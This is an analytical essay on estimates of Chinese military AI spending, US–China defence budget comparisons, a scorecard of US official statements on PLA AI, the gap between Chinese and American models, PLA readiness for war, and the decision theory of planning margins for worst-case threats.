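This calculation treats AI's share of the number of contracts as its share of the money. Only 205 of the AI contracts listed a price, and together they came to $49 million. The rest of the $1.6 billion is an inference about purchases that nobody outside China has seen. The equipment budget also pays for warships and fighter aircraft, which cost far more than software. If the average AI contract were a quarter as large as the average equipment purchase, the estimate would fall to about $400 million.

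The public contract data could also give a much higher figure for military AI spending. The PLA's five main services placed only 3,726 of the contracts. State-owned arms companies, research institutes and regional commands placed the rest, which included orders for ball bearings and toilet seats. About 5 percent of the services' own contracts concerned AI, and applying that share to the equipment budget gives $4.3 billion.

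It is better to treat CSET's figure of $1.6 billion as a rough guess than as a minimum. CSET called it a minimum because the most expensive AI projects are probably secret and much of the money goes to research. Those are good reasons to think the figure is too low, but actual spending could still be below $1.6 billion if CSET's other assumptions are wrong.

In December 2026, *China outspent US on military equipment for third straight year* nevertheless repeated the $1.6 billion estimate and dated the study to 2020, the year of the contracts. China's official defence budget has since grown to $276.7 billion, according to CSIS's *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?*, so the same percentages would now give about $2.2 billion. If AI's share has doubled since 2020, which is plausible given how widely the PLA now asks for language models, the figure would be $4.3 billion. Both figures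 are updates to an old guess, and new evidence about AI's share would be much more useful.

The later procurement data, collected by McFaul and colleagues, include 2,090 priced awards from 2023 and 2024 worth about $535 million. These are small public contracts, and the search used a different definition of AI, so the figure does not show China's total spending on military AI.

### Parity with the United States?

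In *Harnessed Lightning*, CSET judged that the PLA was spending between $1.6 billion and $2.7 billion a year on AI, "likely on par" with the US military. These limits are poorly matched, because the lower is a supposed minimum for equipment purchases in about 2020 and the upper is Acharya and Arnold's maximum for research in 2018. Acharya and Arnold had also asked readers not to cite such component figures on their own.

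For the United States, CSET cited estimates of $800 million to $1.3 billion for AI in 2020, and another $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion for unmanned and autonomous systems. CSET's count of Chinese contracts included such systems, so the comparable American total is $2.5 billion to $4.8 billion. That total covers both research and purchases, so it should be compared with the sum of the two Chinese estimates, roughly $1.9 billion to $4.3 billion. Rough parity was therefore a reasonable reading of the evidence, which was too weak to show which country was ahead.

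The South China Morning Post's *Chinese military may have an edge over US on artificial intelligence research* reported that PLA spending might exceed America's. This exaggerated China's spending, because it follows only if one compares a Chinese figure that includes autonomous vehicles with an American figure that excludes them. The article did give American spending on autonomous systems in a later sentence. It also reported that all but 22 of the PLA's 273 known AI suppliers were under US export controls or sanctions, when CSET had found that only 22 were. That error understated China's access to American technology.

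American military AI spending is hard to measure even though the Pentagon publishes its budget. Acharya and Arnold cited a Bloomberg Government estimate of $4 billion for AI research in 2020, at least three times the AI figures that CSET used for the same year. Since estimates can differ that much even with a published budget, a narrow range for the PLA's spending is suspect.

More recent American figures are larger, but they come from contracts, whose potential value can far exceed the money committed. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, a Brookings study by Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), found 1,743 new federal contracts that mentioned AI between September 2023 and March 2026. The government had committed $7.2 billion to them. Their potential value, the most it could pay if it used every option and placed every order, was $91.8 billion, including $90.7 billion from the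 Defense Department.

The potential value is a ceiling, the most that could be spent under a contract. The Star's *The AI race* (2026) gives the example of a 2025 US Army contract with the software company Palantir, worth "up to" $10 billion. Ceilings have also grown faster than commitments, from about 1.4 times the money committed for federal AI contracts up to January 2022 to nearly 13 times in the latest group. Using America's $90.7 billion and China's $1.6 billion to show that America is far ahead would compare a possible total over many years with a guess about one year.

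The $7.2 billion, a little under $3 billion a year, is a better guide. It covers the whole government, though most of it is probably military. It leaves out contracts whose descriptions do not mention AI, and may count the full value of some contracts in which AI plays a small part. Denford and colleagues' breakdown by industry accounts for only about $4 billion of the $91.8 billion ceiling, so readers cannot tell what most of that money might buy.

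### One defence budget, three totals

CSET's *Harnessed Lightning* derived its estimate of AI spending from China's official defence budget, so any error in that budget affects the estimate too. Some Americans say that China really spends about $700 billion a year on defence. Applied to that total, the same method would have given $5.5 billion for AI.

Senator Dan Sullivan used the $700 billion figure in 2023, and Peters and Beaver think the US government should tell the public about it. Mackenzie Eaglen of the American Enterprise Institute later calculated $711 billion for 2022, according to The Bulwark's *China's Getting Ready to Throw Its Weight Around*. The most detailed reply, *Estimating China's Defense Spending* (Fravel, Gilboy and Heginbotham, 2024), starts from the official budget for 2024, adds "off-budget" items (military costs that China pays from other accounts), and then adjusts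 for lower Chinese prices.

| Item, 2024 | Billion yuan | Billion dollars at the market rate | Billion dollars after adjusting for prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official defence budget | 1,670.0 | 232.0 | 321.0 |
| People's Armed Police | 183.7 | 25.5 | 30.9 |
| Coast Guard | 19.3 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| Defence construction | 5.2 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| Pensions and family support | 267.2 | 37.1 | 79.2 |
| Additional research | 250.5 | 34.8 | 34.8 |
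| Total | 2,396 | 333 | 471 |

Nearly everyone agrees that China has off-budget military spending, but not on how much. The People's Armed Police is a paramilitary force that handles domestic security and would support the PLA in a war. National Review's *China's Hidden Military Spending* put the force's cost at $45 billion in 2022, well above the figures in the table.

A fair comparison also has to count the same items for the United States. Fravel and colleagues criticise a 2020 Heritage Foundation study for taking research out of the American budget while using a Chinese total that included it. When they added veterans' benefits and the coast guard to the American budget, it rose to $1,229 billion, and China's spending was 38 percent of that. Including the whole Department of Homeland Security raised the American total to $1,319 billion and lowered China's share to 36 percent.

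Including spending on veterans is open to question, because much of the $369 billion the United States spends on them is a cost of past wars that adds little to its strength today. Leaving out veterans' benefits, pensions and family support on both sides would raise China's share considerably, to roughly 46 percent, but that is still far from parity.

The adjustment for prices uses purchasing power parity (PPP), an exchange rate based on what money buys in each country. If a haircut costs 28 yuan in China and $10 in America, the PPP rate for haircuts is 2.8 yuan to the dollar. For the Chinese economy as a whole, the World Bank put the rate at 4.2 yuan to the dollar in 2017, when the market rate was about 6.8. A yuan therefore bought about 1.6 times as much as the market rate implied. *Harnessed Lightning* mistakenly says in an endnote that the yuan has more than four times the purchasing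 power of the dollar, apparently from misreading a rate of about four yuan to the dollar. The mistake did not affect the $1.6 billion figure.

The choice of conversion rate can change a spending estimate more than any off-budget item. In an online appendix, Fravel and colleagues put the PLA's 2024 personnel costs at 494.3 billion yuan. The table shows that sum converted at four different rates.

| Exchange rate | Yuan per dollar | PLA personnel costs |
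|---|---|---|
| Market rate | 7.2 | $69 billion |
| Fravel and colleagues' mix of military pay and consumer prices | 3.3 | $150 billion |
| Pay of a Chinese and an American sergeant | 2.7 | $183 billion |
| Military wage rate from a 2019 study by the economist Peter Robertson | 1.2 | $412 billion |

Robertson derived the lowest rate partly from wages' share of the economy and did not compare actual military salaries. Politicians and journalists cited the study widely, but they took less notice when Robertson revised the results downwards in 2022 and 2023.

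Weapons spending is the hardest part to convert to dollars. Fravel and colleagues used the World Bank's rate for machinery and equipment, 9.3 yuan to the dollar, which implies that equipment costs more in China than the market rate suggests. They argue that advanced weapons need imported parts or expensive efforts to replace them. That is reasonable for jet engines and advanced chips, but less so for warships, which China builds in large numbers in its own yards. If equipment still takes 41 percent of the official budget, it cost about $74 billion in 2024 at the machinery rate, $95 billion at the market rate and $163 billion at the rate for the whole economy.

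Chinese engineers and the people who label training images earn less than their American counterparts, but the best chips sell at world prices, or more if they are smuggled. A military AI budget covers both labour and chips, so no single rate for converting yuan to dollars suits all of it.

Fravel and colleagues also argue that if China were spending $700 billion a year, it would have more modern aircraft, nuclear submarines and carriers than it does. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a fleet takes decades of spending to build, and China could spend heavily for several years before its fleet caught up.

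The $700 billion figure does not come from the Pentagon's public estimates. The Pentagon's 2024 report put Chinese military spending at $330 billion to $450 billion (Bertuca, 2024, *DOD estimates actual Chinese military spending between $330B and $450B*). The top of that range is slightly below the $471 billion that Fravel and colleagues estimated while arguing against inflated estimates. The gap between the Pentagon's figures and China's has narrowed as a share of China's official budget. According to CSIS, the Pentagon said in 2002 that China might be spending at least four times its official budget, and in 2025 that it might be spending 32 to 63 percent more than that budget.

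News reports can still inflate a careful range when they repeat it. *China declared a defense budget of $277 billion for 2026*, from the Ukrainian news agency UNN, says that the Pentagon estimates the real cost at $526 billion. That is almost exactly the new budget plus 90 percent, the top of the Pentagon's 2024 range. The Pentagon's 2025 range would give about $365 billion to $451 billion.

### Has China overtaken America in buying weapons?

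On 4 December 2026, CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* described a study by the Long Term Strategy Group, a Washington consultancy. The study estimated that the PLA spent $158 billion on procurement in 2024, about $6 billion more than the Pentagon.

Jackie Deal, who founded the consultancy, said it had estimated what comparable systems would cost the United States rather than converting Chinese spending into dollars. The CIA used a similar method for the Soviet Union because it had no usable Soviet budget data. The method avoids the choice of exchange rate and usefully estimates what America would have to pay for the same things, but it does not measure what China paid. A ship that China builds cheaply counts at the American price, so the total rises with American shipbuilding costs even if China buys nothing more.

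The method also depends on deciding which systems are comparable. An analyst who treats a Chinese fighter as equal to an American one will assign it the American fighter's price, so overestimating its quality means overestimating spending. Using that spending estimate as evidence of the fighter's quality would then be circular.

A lead of $6 billion is about 4 percent of the Pentagon's total, so a small pricing error would reverse it. The consultancy's estimate is good evidence that China buys weapons on a scale similar to America's, but weak evidence that it buys more. The United States spends far more on defence overall, including on the maintenance and training that make weapons usable.

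*China outspent US on military equipment for third straight year* contrasts the study of 2024 spending with a warning from Swaine's paper on threat inflation, but that paper dates from June 2022 and so cannot be a reply to the study. The article also quotes President Trump, who was asking Congress for $1.5 trillion for defence, as saying that China spends "over 4 Trillion Dollars, including Subsidies" on its military. That would be more than fourteen times the official budget and nearly a fifth of the Chinese economy. No published estimate is close to that figure, and the total could be that large only if it included a great deal of civilian industry.

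### If all AI is military AI

A more basic objection is that military budgets are the wrong thing to measure. The Next Web argued in 2019, under the slogan "All AI is military AI", that it does not matter which ministry pays for a discovery, because the software behind Alibaba's fashion recommendations could just as easily be adapted to guide missiles.

The objection is partly right, and has become stronger since 2019. The PLA can now download a capable open-weight model for free, so a large gain in capability might add almost nothing to its budget. If a given level of AI performance gets cheaper every year, a constant budget also buys more of it, and an estimate in dollars will not show the improvement.

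But if all of China's civilian AI counts as military, so does all of America's, and Acharya and Arnold expected a comparison that included private investment to favour the United States. The 2019 study found that the two governments were spending amounts of the same order of magnitude, and that China was probably not dramatically ahead. The Next Web, which compared only government research, misreported the study as showing that China was probably outspending America on AI research overall.

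Adapting civilian AI is also harder than the fashion example suggests. A program trained on millions of clear photographs of clothes has learned very little about a warship under cloud or a submarine in a noisy sea, so a unit that gets its model free still has to pay for ocean recordings to train it.

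## How have US statements on the pace of Chinese military AI held up?

Americans in and around the government have warned about Chinese military AI for years, but events have proved very few of their public statements right or wrong. Most describe what China wants, give no deadline, or concern the 2030s. The official assessments have usually been more cautious than the claims made by people who quote them.

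Statements about Chinese military AI may concern the gap between the best Chinese and American models, the PLA's experiments with AI, or how well its units could use AI in a war. China's models have come closer to America's than some well-informed people expected, and the PLA is clearly experimenting. There is little public evidence that its units could use AI skilfully in a war.

### Two warnings from 2021

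In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created to advise on AI and defence, published its final report. The commissioners, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, wrote that China had the power, talent and ambition to overtake the United States as the world's leader in AI "in the next decade if current trends do not change". They also warned that American forces could lose their technical advantage within a decade unless they adopted AI faster.

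Both warnings run until about 2031, and both are conditional. The Pentagon has since tried to speed up. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, describes a January 2026 strategy in which the department said that moving too slowly was a bigger risk than moving imperfectly. The commissioners can explain a continued American lead in 2031 by saying that the country listened to them, or a Chinese lead by saying that it didn't. That is reasonable for a body whose job was to change policy, but the outcome can hardly prove them wrong.

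In October 2021 Nicolas Chaillan, who had just resigned as the US Air Force's first chief software officer, told the Financial Times that America had "no competing fighting chance against China in 15 to 20 years", and that it was "already a done deal". He complained that the Pentagon was slow and that Google was reluctant to work with it on AI, while Chinese companies had to help their government.

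Nobody can check Chaillan's claim about the 2030s until 2036 at the earliest. His claim that the contest was already over looks wrong, since five years later the US still has the best publicly available models. He knew the Pentagon's failings first-hand, but they were evidence about only the American side of his comparison.

### What officials and their advisers wrote

The Pentagon's annual reports to Congress on the Chinese military contain its fullest public statements about the PLA's AI. In the 2024 edition, the Pentagon wrote that China "aims to overtake the West in AI R&D by 2025" and to lead the world by 2030. China's 2017 plan aimed only for some Chinese AI technologies and applications to reach a world-leading level by 2025. The Pentagon therefore slightly inflated China's aim, though it did not predict that China would achieve it.

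The latest edition is the Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), published that December under the Pentagon's new name. The department examined what Chinese arms makers had advertised in 2024, including a two-seat J-20 fighter meant to control drones, and aircraft that could release swarms. It judged that the AI features were either "aspirational future-oriented claims" or modest abilities for narrow tasks. The unmanned systems generally still needed people to program fixed targets in advance, fly them remotely or give them other extensive help. The PLA was still working out its theory and doctrine for intelligentized warfare.

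The department also thought a shortage of high-performance AI chips had held back China's AI industry in 2024, although companies were finding ways round it. Huawei, for example, had used shell companies to obtain about two million chip dies from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer.

The account is careful, but its main weakness is its age. Nearly all its material on military AI describes 2024, and the PLA didn't begin asking for DeepSeek's models until 2025. Anyone who relies on it in December 2026 could easily underestimate what the PLA has done since.

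The report's opening summary is more alarming. The department wrote that China "continues to accelerate" its development of military AI and expects to have, by the end of 2027, forces that could win a war over Taiwan. Both statements may be true, since an army can speed up its research with little yet to show for it, and can overestimate its chances in a war. But someone who read only the summary would not learn that the advertised AI was modest.

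The US intelligence agencies have concentrated on China's aims. Their annual threat assessment of March 2025 stated that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030, as Dawn reported. The words "almost certainly" apply to the existence of the strategy, and China had published one. They do not apply to its success, though a hurried reader could think so. The agencies also judged that the PLA probably planned to use language models to create fake news, imitate people and enable attacks on networks. They described progress on the forces that China could use to capture Taiwan as "steady but uneven", according to BusinessWorld's *China poses biggest military, cyber threat to US, intel chiefs say*.

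In March 2026 US intelligence agencies called China "the most capable competitor" to the United States in AI, which puts China second, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told a House committee that Beijing "aims to displace the US as the global AI leader by 2030", according to New Kerala's *China Aims for AI Supremacy by 2030, Builds Military for Taiwan Option*. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2026) cautioned in its introduction against thinking that every global problem directly threatens America. The National Interest complained that the agencies had hedged on the most pressing threats, including the most likely course of a crisis over Taiwan.

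Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, spoke in August 2026 at an AI event that the news site Breitbart held in Washington. The Russian state news agency RIA Novosti covered it in *Китай может обойти США в технологической гонке по ИИ, заявили в Пентагоне* (2026) ("China may overtake the US in the AI technology race, the Pentagon says"). The article quotes one sentence from Michael, in Russian translation, in which he warned that American military and economic superiority would be at risk if America did not lead in AI. He gave no date or probability in that sentence, so the headline goes further than the quotation.

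Researchers who advise the government have made statements that are easier to test. Stokes, of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told a congressional commission in February 2024 that public information about the PLA fielding particular AI systems "remains sparse" (*Military Artificial Intelligence, the People’s Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*). He thought none of the PLA's weapons seemed to have meaningful AI-based autonomy. He expected the PLA to use AI relatively early in maintenance and logistics, because those jobs resemble commercial ones.

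A US Air Force research institute was less specific in August 2023. According to The Washington Times (2023), it assessed that the PLA was building AI-related weapons systems in seven areas, from space operations to training, and described a Chinese push to be the first to use AI on the battlefield. If that was China's aim, others used AI in combat first. The intelligence agencies noted in 2026 that AI had already influenced targeting in recent conflicts, and the PLA has not fought a major war since 1979.

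### The scorecard

| Speaker and date | Claim | Deadline | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI commission, March 2021 | China could overtake America in AI if trends continue | About 2031 | Not yet due, and conditional |
| Chaillan, October 2021 | America will have no fighting chance against China | 2036–2041 | Not yet due |
| Chaillan, October 2021 | The contest is already over | October 2021 | Contradicted by later evidence |
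| Air Force institute, August 2023 | The PLA is building AI-related weapons systems in seven areas | None | Too vague to score |
| Stokes, February 2024 | The PLA will use AI early in maintenance and logistics | None | Right so far about warehouses |
| Pentagon, December 2024 | China aims to overtake the West in AI research | 2025 | A statement of aim; China missed it if the best models are the measure |
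| Intelligence agencies, March 2025 | China has a strategy to become the most influential AI power | 2030 | Right about the aim; success not yet due |
| Intelligence agencies, March 2025 | The PLA probably plans to use language models for fakery and network attacks | None | Purchasing notices support the plan; actual use is unproven |
| Department of War, December 2025 | Advertised AI features are aspirational or modest, and the PLA is still experimenting | Describes 2024 | Agrees with the public evidence |
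| Department of War, December 2025 | China expects to be able to win a war over Taiwan | End of 2027 | Not yet due, and only partly about AI |
| Intelligence agencies, March 2026 | China is America's most capable competitor in AI | March 2026 | Right about models |
| Michael, August 2026 | American superiority is at risk if America does not lead | None | Too vague to score |

Even for 2025, the deadline that has passed, the result depends on the measure. China had arguably met the target well before then in research output, because its researchers were publishing more AI papers than Americans were, but its best models were still behind in quality.

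Only one remark in the table has clearly proved wrong, and the man who made it had just left the government. But the official record looks better than it should, because none of these officials predicted when the PLA would have a particular AI capability. A statement that China "aims" to lead by 2030, for example, is almost impossible to disprove. The missile estimates of 1960 gave numbers of launchers for specific years, so historians could later show that they were several times too high.

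Classified estimates may well include dates and probabilities, but nobody outside the government can score them while they are secret, and the missile estimates stayed secret for decades. Officials also have a good reason to be vague in public if precise wording would reveal how they know something. The table therefore can't show whether the secret estimates are better or worse than the public ones.

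### How far behind are China's models?

The gap between the best US and Chinese models is the easiest part of the comparison to measure, because anyone can give both the same tests. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about AI research, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December 2026. He used scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models on many kinds of task. The research group Epoch AI looked only at cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published in October 2026.

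DeepSeek also acknowledged when it released its V4 model that it trailed the leading American systems by roughly three to six months, according to The Cipher Brief. A company has little reason to invent such a weakness, so this supports the outside measurements.

Raschka and Epoch AI compared downloadable models with closed ones, which serves as a comparison of China with America only because the best downloadable models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American. Their figures also leave out unreleased models. American laboratories have stronger models than those they sell, and Carlos Perez, a security specialist, told The Cipher Brief that China has unreleased models too, so the real gap could be smaller or larger than the public one.

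The choice of test probably explains much of the difference between the three-month and seven-month estimates. A hacking test is closer to military work than a general test is, so a defence ministry should probably give more weight to Epoch AI's figure. Neither test measures how well a model would find a warship hidden by cloud.

A lag in months also doesn't show how far apart the models are in ability. Suppose the length of task that the best models can finish doubles every year. The leader's models can then finish tasks about 1.5 times as long (2^(7/12)) as those of a country seven months behind. If the doubling time falls to four months, the same lag means the leader's models can finish tasks 3.4 times as long. China could therefore stay seven months behind while the gap in ability grows.

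The ranking is different for an army that insists on running a model on its own machines. Raschka put the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind the closed models, which makes it worse than China's best. American forces can also use closed models, but The Cipher Brief notes that the Pentagon can reach OpenAI's only through the cloud. An enemy would try to cut that connection early in a war.

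### DeepSeek and the two-year lead

In early 2024 some people who knew the industry well thought China was much further behind. Joe Tsai, the chairman of Alibaba, said in April that Chinese developers were possibly two years behind the American leaders. In May Schmidt put the American lead at two or three years. That was consistent with his commission's 2021 warning, since China could be two years behind in 2024 and ahead by 2031. In December he told ABC News that he used to think America was a couple of years ahead, but that China had caught up remarkably in the previous six months.

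The following month DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. On several mathematics and programming tests, it scored about as well as o1, which OpenAI had first made available four months earlier. By that comparison, the gap was four months, one-sixth of a two-year estimate.

That is the harshest way to score Tsai and Schmidt. OpenAI had already announced a stronger model, o3, in December, so the four-month figure understates how far R1 was behind the best American work. The two-year figure may also have been nearly right when they gave it. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023, and more than a year later few Chinese models could match it. Tsai and Schmidt were describing the lead at the time, and the mistake was expecting it to last.

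R1 is therefore good evidence that well-informed people underestimated how quickly Chinese developers would catch up, but weak evidence of an intelligence failure. Neither man was speaking for the government, and no US agency is known to have published a figure for the gap before R1. The Department of War later acknowledged that Chinese models had narrowed the gap during 2024.

### The PLA's experiments

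The claim that the PLA is experimenting widely with AI is about as well supported as any in this field. It is consistent with the thousands of requests that Probasco and colleagues collected. *Artificial Eyes*, by Recorded Future, a company that sells cyber threat intelligence, concludes that the PLA has probably bought generative AI for intelligence work. The Department of War reported that AI and unmanned systems increasingly appear in PLA exercises and training.

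It is much harder to establish how far the experiments have got. Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, concluded that nobody can accurately measure how far the PLA has integrated AI into its current forces. Experts who spoke to Euronews (2026) were also cautious. One gave no weight to Chinese videos of military robots, because the makers control the whole scene and someone off-screen may be steering the robot.

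This uncertainty affects reassuring statements too. Stokes called the public evidence of fielded systems sparse, but he added that software is harder to observe than drones or ships and that China might one day make a breakthrough in secret. His remark about autonomous weapons described what appeared to be true in February 2024, and the PLA may have made progress in the almost three years since.

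### Could PLA units use AI well in a war?

In November 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published *Peace Disease*, a study of the PLA's readiness for war (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman 2026). The study uses Chinese and other documents, and interviews with military operators from the United States, Australia, India, Japan, the Philippines and Taiwan who had dealt with the PLA directly. The title refers to what happens to an army that has gone too long without fighting.

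They found that the PLA had improved almost across the board, but that it could still face serious difficulties in wartime:

- A military commander and a political commissar share authority over units, which could cause confusion and slow decisions in combat. Purges have also removed many operational commanders.
- The army, navy, air force and rocket force would probably find it hard to fight together in a major war.
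- The PLA could struggle with "dynamic targeting", which means quickly finding, attacking and assessing targets that nobody had planned for in advance.
- Submarine and anti-submarine warfare remain a serious weakness.
- Corruption has led to defective equipment, false training certificates and invented maintenance records.

Training is a particular concern because exercises are often scripted, predictable or too easy, according to the study covered in Ma (2026), *China’s military suffers from 'peace disease' despite massive spending on weapons*. Chinese writers have called pilot training "nanny-style", and one mistake can end a career. The air force last shot down a crewed aircraft in 1967, and observers told the researchers that it is far better at hitting stationary targets than moving ones.

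Jones and colleagues write that China is putting significant resources into AI and other new technologies, but that equipment and technology do not translate directly into military effectiveness. This point is persuasive, but it applies to every army and does not show how much AI has improved the PLA's performance.

AI might reduce some of the weaknesses. A program that recognises ships and tracks them across several sensors would help with dynamic targeting, and better sonar analysis would help against submarines. The PLA has asked suppliers for both, which shows that it wants to fix these problems, but the CSIS study suggests that it hasn't yet done so. A working tool could quickly improve a unit that was otherwise well trained.

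AI would do much less to fix the command structure, and false records could make the AI itself unreliable. A program that learns from invented maintenance logs will predict breakdowns badly, and an officer who has seen only scripted exercises will have little idea when to distrust it. The PLA seems to know about part of this problem. Its newspaper called for action against models that alter facts to suit their users' biases, according to Liu (2026) in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*. The same newspaper has long said that AI can't replace commanders, but Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, thinks the PLA may no longer be able to keep that assurance.

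The CSIS researchers deliberately looked for weaknesses because they thought other studies of the PLA overwhelmingly stressed its strengths, and such a search would find some in any army. They acknowledge that American forces would also face serious challenges against a major power. Most of their foreign witnesses are unnamed, and people who meet the PLA at sea or in the air in peacetime see only part of what it can do. One of the researchers, Eric Heginbotham, also co-wrote the study that disputed the $700 billion estimate of China's defence spending, so the two works are not entirely independent.

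Other American reports describe the same training more favourably. *China Expanding Joint Forces Training Centers and OPFOR* (T2COM, 2026), from the US Army's training command, calls the PLA a "learning adversary" that is improving rapidly through realistic exercises against dedicated opposing units. *Learning Without Bleeding* (Lee and Bondar, 2026), also published by CSIS, describes how the PLA turns lessons from the drone war in Ukraine into training, purchases and changes to its forces.

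These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The Army mainly described how fast the PLA is improving, while Jones and colleagues judged whether it is ready for a major war. Training at the best centres may also be far more realistic than training in ordinary units. But if the Army is right about the speed of improvement, the CSIS findings could be out of date within a few years.

The Pentagon is also uncertain about the PLA's readiness. In December 2025 it reported that the Communist Party had removed or was investigating eight of the 42 military members chosen for the party's Central Committee in 2022. It thought the removals probably affect the PLA's progress towards its 2027 goals, but found it difficult to tell how much. It linked corruption to faulty lids on missile silos and possibly to the sinking of a new submarine at its pier, and said the purges might make the PLA stronger in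 the long run. In March 2024 General He Weidong, one of China's most senior officers, criticised poor equipment and false reports to the leadership, and a year later the authorities reportedly detained him too.

### Evidence about the wrong thing

Many claims about the PLA rest on evidence about other things, such as the performance of Chinese AI models. The Cipher Brief argues that an American lead of a few months in models is "effectively meaningless from a military standpoint", because armed forces need years to absorb AI. That reasoning is sound, but it also means that China's near-parity in models is weak evidence about the PLA. To compare the two countries' armed forces, we need to know which started earlier and learns faster, and chatbot tests don't measure that.

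The same article nevertheless concludes that China can put its technology companies to work for its military "tomorrow", while America has to pass a bill first. This overstates China's speed and understates America's. The PLA has to advertise, choose suppliers and test products like any other buyer, and it often excludes companies less than three years old. The article itself reports that American companies were supplying advanced models to the Pentagon under contracts signed in 2025. Aaron Estes, a former defence official quoted in the article, says that most military AI programmes get stuck between the prototype and trusted use. He was talking about the Pentagon, but there is no obvious reason why the PLA would not have the same problem.

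A more common mistake is to treat evidence of experiments as evidence of use. A week after the Pentagon published its December 2025 report, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank, summarised it in *China's Rapid Military Build-Up Highlighted in New Report* (2025). According to the summary, the report highlights the PLA's commitment to "increasing its reliance" on AI. An army that relies on AI would struggle without it, but the Pentagon had described an army still experimenting. Not every retelling exaggerated the PLA's use of AI. Noury (2025), in *China's military buildup makes US increasingly vulnerable, DOD says*, reported on the warheads and aircraft carriers without mentioning AI.

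The PLA's poor training limits the value of AI for some tasks more than others. People who think the threat is overstated can make a similar mistake by treating that poor training as evidence that Chinese AI is harmless. An amphibious invasion needs thousands of people to work together under fire, so weak commanders and false records would limit what AI could add. But a small team of hackers can benefit from a better model almost at once. The Department of War reported that by 2024 hackers linked to the Chinese state were already using AI to scout networks, deceive people into giving them access and refine their commands. For that kind of work, the gap between the models matters much more than the PLA's training.

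## Is it safer to assume the worst?

There are good reasons to assume the worst about a rival. A rival government can change its intentions quickly, but the countries it threatens need years to build ships and train crews, so planners who wait for proof of hostile intent may start too late. Intelligence services exist partly to give warning, and a warning is of little use once the danger is certain. Overestimating a rival is also easier to undo than underestimating it, because a country can scrap missiles it didn't need but may never recover from a defeat.

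During the Cold War, American analysts thought it safer to assume the worst, because an underestimate "could bring disaster and defeat", while an overestimate would bring only "over insurance". Garthoff recounts this in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, an essay in the CIA's *Watching the Bear* collection. Some analysts also doubted that anyone could judge a rival's intentions. In a comment on the essay, Douglas MacEachin, who had run the CIA's analysis, called trying to assess Soviet intentions the biggest trap in writing National Intelligence Estimates.

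But planners who ignore intentions have usually assumed hostile ones. British nuclear missiles could destroy American cities, but Washington doesn't plan against them because it doesn't consider Britain hostile. Intentions can also improve quickly. In November 1988, US agencies did not expect Moscow to accept a NATO proposal under which the Warsaw Pact would scrap huge numbers of tanks and NATO only a few. According to Garthoff, the Pact's members agreed to those terms within two years.

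### How large should the margin be?

Suppose a navy has to decide how many enemy AI-guided drones to prepare for. Each drone it has failed to prepare for costs it an amount a, and each one it has prepared for that never appears costs it b. Let F(x) be the chance that the true number is x or less. If the navy already plans for x drones, preparing for one more saves a with probability 1 − F(x) and wastes b with probability F(x). It should keep adding until the expected saving equals the expected waste:

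a(1 − F(x)) = bF(x), which gives F(x) = a/(a + b).

Expected losses are lowest when a country prepares for the a/(a + b) quantile of the forecast, where a is the loss from each drone it failed to prepare for and b is the loss from each preparation it didn't need. If a is four times b, this is the 80th percentile. If they are equal, it is the median.

Suppose the navy's analysts give a best estimate of 1,000 drones, and the true number follows a log-normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 in natural logarithms. The 80th percentile is about 1,520. The navy should prepare for 1,520 drones but keep 1,000 as its best estimate.

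This argument supports caution, but far less than assuming the worst would involve. The navy still accepts a one-in-five chance of having too few defences. Preparing for the 99th percentile, about 3,200 drones, would be justified only if failing to prepare for a drone were 99 times as bad as preparing for one that never comes.

The rule also assumes that every missed drone does the same harm. A shortfall of 50 might hardly matter, while one of 500 might mean losing an island. Harm that rises this steeply justifies a larger margin, but the size of that margin would then depend on the extreme cases, which analysts usually know least about.

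### Counting the same caution twice

An analyst who knows that the navy fears a shortfall might report 1,520 as the best estimate. The navy's planners, who take the figure at face value, then add their own 52 percent margin and prepare for 2,320 drones. If the finance ministry's reviewers also treat that as a best estimate, they will budget for 3,530. The table shows the average loss from each plan, counting each missed drone as four wasted preparations.

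| Plan | Drones prepared for | Chance of a shortfall | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 1,000 | 50% | 1,280 |
| One margin | 1,520 | 20% | 940 |
| Two margins | 2,320 | 5% | 1,320 |
| Three margins | 3,530 | 0.6% | 2,420 |

Adding the margin once lowers the average loss by about a quarter, but adding it twice makes the loss slightly higher than it would be with no margin. The planners have acted as though missing a drone were 21 times as bad as preparing unnecessarily, although nobody involved believes that.

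According to Garthoff, nobody ever asked directly whether American policy should deal with the most likely Soviet threat or the most dangerous one. That was a decision for policymakers, but analysts sometimes made it for them by leaning towards the most plausible worst case. Policymakers could then easily add their own allowance for error to an estimate that was already cautious.

A raised estimate also misleads anyone who faces different consequences from being wrong. An official considering a pre-emptive strike might start a needless war by overestimating the rival's drones. If overestimating is four times as harmful for that official as underestimating, the right number to act on is the 20th percentile, about 660 drones. No single margin built into the estimate suits both the official and the navy, but each can work out their own from an honest best estimate and the spread around it.

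### What "over insurance" leaves out

The most obvious harm from overestimating a rival is wasted money, but even that is hard to measure. After the missile gap, the United States built more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles by 1965, when the Soviet Union had about 209 operational launchers. However, American officials had learned of their mistake in 1961, so it cannot explain everything they built afterwards. Garthoff finds it hard to judge how much the estimates affected American programmes.

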